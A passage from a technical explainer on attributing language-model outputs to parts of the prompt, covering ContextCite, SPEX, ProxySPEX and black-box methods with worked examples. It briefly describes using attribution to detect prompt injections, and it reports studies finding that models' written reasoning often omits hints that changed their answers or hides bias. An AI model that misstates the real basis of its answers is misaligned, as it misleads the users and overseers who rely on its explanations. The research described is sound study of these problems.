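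*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious features. Whether they can probably depends on the data as well as the method. Tabular data is the easiest case, because every feature has a name. If the lender uses the postcode-only model, a SHAP chart with marginal replacement will put postcode at the top even if nobody suspected it.

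Once someone suspects that a model relies on a feature, changing that feature and rerunning the model is usually a better test than another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which networks relied on the tag. The lender can confirm that its model uses postcode by submitting the two invented applicants. But neither the chart nor the test shows that postcode is spurious, and the lender would need to know why people repay their loans to establish that.

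## Explaining the outputs of language models

A model that scores loan applications takes named columns and returns one score, whereas a language model takes a prompt that may run to thousands of words and returns text. An analyst can still explain that text by removing parts of the prompt, but first has to decide what counts as a part, what to put in its place, and which number to record.

### Turning a prompt into features and a reply into a number

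A part can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), parts may also be worked examples or earlier turns of a conversation. Smaller parts give a more detailed explanation, but there are more of them and they depend on each other more. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) mostly use sentences in *ContextCite*. When they tried single words, their method predicted the effects of removing parts less accurately.

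The analyst can delete part of the text or replace it with a neutral placeholder. Deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. A placeholder avoids some of these problems but produces unnatural text.

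The number is usually the probability of the original reply. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. To score the original reply under a changed prompt, the analyst feeds the reply back in and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The product shrinks quickly as replies get longer (100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so researchers use logarithms or a per-token average. The score measures how likely the model is to write the same words again, so it can fall even when the new prompt leads to the same answer in different words.

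### ContextCite

ContextCite is close to LIME with every altered input weighted equally. It takes four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into d sentences.
2. Create random versions of the text, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. For each version, compute the probability p of the original reply and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Use the Lasso to fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The weights are the sentences' scores.

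Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a weighted sum better than probabilities do. The probability of a long reply is tiny, so its log-odds are nearly the same as its log-probability.

The user can also explain a single statement in the reply. ContextCite then tracks only that statement's probability, given the reply up to that point. This can hide a source's indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second statement follows from the first, so removing the source of the birth year may not change the second statement's probability.

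In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. To find which sentences mattered, ContextCite needed only 32 versions of the text with random sentences removed, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the changes in the model's output, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of their separate effects. In theory, the number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

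Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They measured how far the reply's log-probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. Using 32 versions of the source text with sentences deleted, ContextCite generally matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning or deleting one sentence at a time. Both measures rely on deletion, as ContextCite does, so they may share its errors.

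One practical use is finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document the model will read. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. Prompt injection is a favourable case because one passage has a large effect that nothing else in the text can produce.

### Two passages that state the same fact

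Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened and contains two news reports, both of which say 1932. The model answers "1932" with a probability of 0.95 if the prompt keeps at least one report, and 0.05 if both are removed. In a second prompt, report A says that the bridge opened in the same year as the library, and report B says that the library opened in 1932, so the model needs both.

| Reports kept | Same fact in both | Half the answer in each |
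|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Only B | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first prompt works like the loan model in which either feature is enough, so removing one report at a time fails to show that either report matters. The second prompt works like the loan model in which both features are needed.

ContextCite does better than single removals because it removes several sentences at once. The two probabilities correspond to log-odds of 2.94 and −2.94, a gap of 5.89. Including a report raises the log-odds by this full gap in half of the random versions, so each report gets a weight of about 2.94, before the Lasso shrinks it a little. But the weights are the same for the second prompt, so ContextCite, like LIME with equal weights, doesn't distinguish a repeated fact from two halves of an answer. For the first prompt, its weighted sum also predicts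 that removing report A alone would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.81, but the probability would actually stay at 0.95.

More copies make the problem worse. If five reports give the year, each matters only when the other four are removed, which lowers its weight to about 0.37. On average, only one random version in 32 removes all five, so a run of 32 versions has a 36% chance of including none that do, in which case ContextCite would find no effect.

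Repeated facts are common in the documents people give to language models. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined MMDocRAG, a benchmark of questions about documents, and found that in 24% of its lists of candidate quotes, a quote outside the answer key stated the same fact as one in the key.

The model's memory can act as another source. If it learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, it may give the right answer without any reports. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can show if a claim came from the supplied text or from memory. Across six models, removing one passage at a time gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67 (0.5 is guessing), and removing the whole text gave 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one of the models with 64 versions per claim, scored 0.51. The deletion scores can still be correct despite these results, because they measure whether the answer depends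 on a passage, and an answer with two adequate sources doesn't depend on either one.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

To separate repeated facts from combined ones, a method has to measure interactions. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three, so testing them all is impossible. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few groups matter and that these are small. They write the model's output for a set S of kept parts as a sum over groups T:

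f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T).

A group's term F(T) is added when S contains an even number of the group's members and subtracted when it contains an odd number. In log-odds, the term for each single report is −1.47 in both bridge prompts. The term for the pair differs between the prompts. It is −1.47 when the reports repeat each other and +1.47 when the model needs both.

SPEX finds the large terms with a technique from telecommunications:

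1. It chooses which parts to hide in a pattern that merges all the terms into a small number of bins, 256 in the main experiments. Since few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term.
2. It repeats the queries with shifted patterns. Each shift flips a term's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which parts belong to the group, so the sequence of flips identifies the group. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, which allows SPEX to identify the group even if the measurements are noisy.
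3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which exposes others in the same bins, and searches again.

SPEX does this with three different sets of bins, so it needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n queries for n parts. To measure faithfulness, Kang and colleagues hid random parts of each input 10,000 times and calculated R² between the explanation's predictions and the model's actual outputs. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. All the methods in the same row had the same number of queries.

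| Task | Input length | Queries | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions across several articles | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
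| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Shapley values are designed to divide up a total rather than to predict the output for random subsets, so SHAP's negative scores are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The measure is also of little use for judging the effect of small edits to the prompt, because if each word of a 1,000-word review has an even chance of staying, nearly every test version is missing between 450 and 550 words. SPEX therefore predicts the model's behaviour better than LIME does when about half the words are missing, but this advantage may or may not carry over to the text as written.

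For the questions that drew on several articles, Kang and colleagues also compared the groups SPEX found with the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the marked sentences are a flat list, which doesn't show how they combine. Agreement with the list is evidence that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it described their interaction correctly. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

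*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries about tenfold for the same faithfulness. It hides parts of the input at random, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the explanation's terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in two of its tests. Trees suit this job because important groups of parts tend to contain smaller important groups. For the strongest groups in a film-review task and an image-caption task, removing one member left another important group more than 80% of the time.

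These experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words and 1,792 to 7,168 for a text of 128 sentences. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than a Lasso without interactions, which is essentially what ContextCite fits. ProxySPEX does badly when a group matters but its smaller subgroups don't, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

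ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX, also trains boosted trees but calculates Shapley interaction values from them exactly and much faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report that it had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, with both few and many queries. ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' errors, as RegressionMSR does. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, because with more parts it can add more noise than it removes. Many of the 54 datasets are tables whose models are boosted trees, which may favour ProxySHAP, but it also had lower errors than ProxySPEX on language and image models.

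### The cost of long inputs, and what access each method needs

If each query takes a second and they run one after another, ContextCite's 32 versions take about half a minute. SPEX would take almost 12 hours for a text of 1,000 to 2,000 words, and a tenth as many queries would still take over an hour. Running the queries in parallel is faster but costs the same. ContextCite can reuse its versions for every statement in a reply, so explaining a second statement takes very little extra computation.

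All of these methods need probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Some services return probabilities only for text the model has just generated. That is enough for a one-word answer such as "True", but not for scoring a fixed paragraph under a changed prompt. For short answers, the analyst can instead ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. With 100 repetitions, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of five percentage points, and the explanation requires 100 times as many queries. Long replies almost never recur word for word, so counting doesn't work for them.

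Two methods use only the prompt and the model's output text. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, changes the prompt, measures how far the new outputs are from the original ones, and fits a weighted sum as LIME does. The result depends on how the analyst measures the distance between two texts. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train one network to score how well prompt sentences and reply sentences fit together, and use it to train a second network that produces the explanations. The networks must be trained for each language model, but explaining an output then requires no further queries. Because the method doesn't query the model about the particular prompt, the explanation may reflect what usually matters in similar texts.

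An analyst with access to the model's gradients can save queries in another way. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token alone. The number of evaluations needed depends on the accuracy required but not on the prompt's length. The method's guarantee assumes that the influence of complicated interactions fades quickly, and tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, were consistent with this. Estimating single removals faster doesn't help with repeated facts, however, because both bridge reports would still get zero.

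| Method | Access | Queries per explanation | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probabilities | 32 to 256 | Each sentence's average effect |
| SPEX | Probabilities or scores | 16,000 to 43,000 at the main setting | Groups of parts |
| ProxySPEX | Probabilities or scores | About 770 to 37,000 in tests on text | Groups of parts |
| Liaw and colleagues | Gradients | Independent of prompt length | Removal of each token alone |
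| Dehghani | Text | 30 to 60 in most tests | Each word's effect |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Text, plus training for each model | None after training | Each sentence's estimated influence |

### Whether the model's own reasons can replace these tests

Asking a language model why it gave an answer takes a single query, but Kang and colleagues point out that the stated reason is just another output of the model, with the same limitations as the answer.

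The source a model cites may not be what caused its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the text supports its claim, but deleting that sentence and running the model again would show that it caused the claim. A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

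Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing an input and checking whether the reasons mention the change. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates may differ for newer models, but the test shows that reasoning can look complete and still leave out the feature that decided the answer.

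*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used more natural changes. A second language model rewrote questions to change one concept, such as a person's gender or a medical symptom. The researchers then compared each concept's measured effect with the importance the explanations gave it. Some explanations hid the influence of a social bias, and others were misleading about which medical evidence had affected the answer.

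If a model's explanation leaves out a hint that changed its answer, that is strong evidence against the stated reason, but mentioning a feature is only weak evidence that the feature mattered. The test also has to suit the claim. Suppose reports A and B give the same year for a bridge, and the model says it took the year from A. Deleting A changes nothing because B still gives the year, yet the claim could be true. The analyst would have to delete both reports and then restore A, and even that would show only that A is enough to produce the answer. Stated reasons are therefore most useful as a quick way to find features to test. If a model says it rejected a job application because of a gap in employment, the employer can fill the gap and run the application again.

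### Which words mattered and what the model did with them

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem. In the original, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one person. In the variant, the trolley is already heading away from the five, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The sensible answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

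SHAP gave the most negative values to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both appearances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". A follow-up, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" had little effect, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is a good example of an explanation that led to a test and was supported by the result, though a separate test replacing four other words would have been a useful comparison.

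Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been over-fitted to the original dilemma. That is plausible, but the attributions don't establish it. The four words might have triggered a memorised answer or led the model to misread "away", and synonyms should help in either case. Llama 3.2 3B failed about as often as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different interactions, including one among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting the sentence about stretching raised Llama's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever.

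Butler and colleagues make the same distinction in *ProxySPEX*. Their method shows which combinations of inputs matter, and they regard this as a first step towards finding out how the model computes its answer from them. The second step requires looking inside the model. In the bridge example, even a perfect list of interactions would not show whether the model copied the year from one report, compared the two, or used them to confirm a date learned in training.
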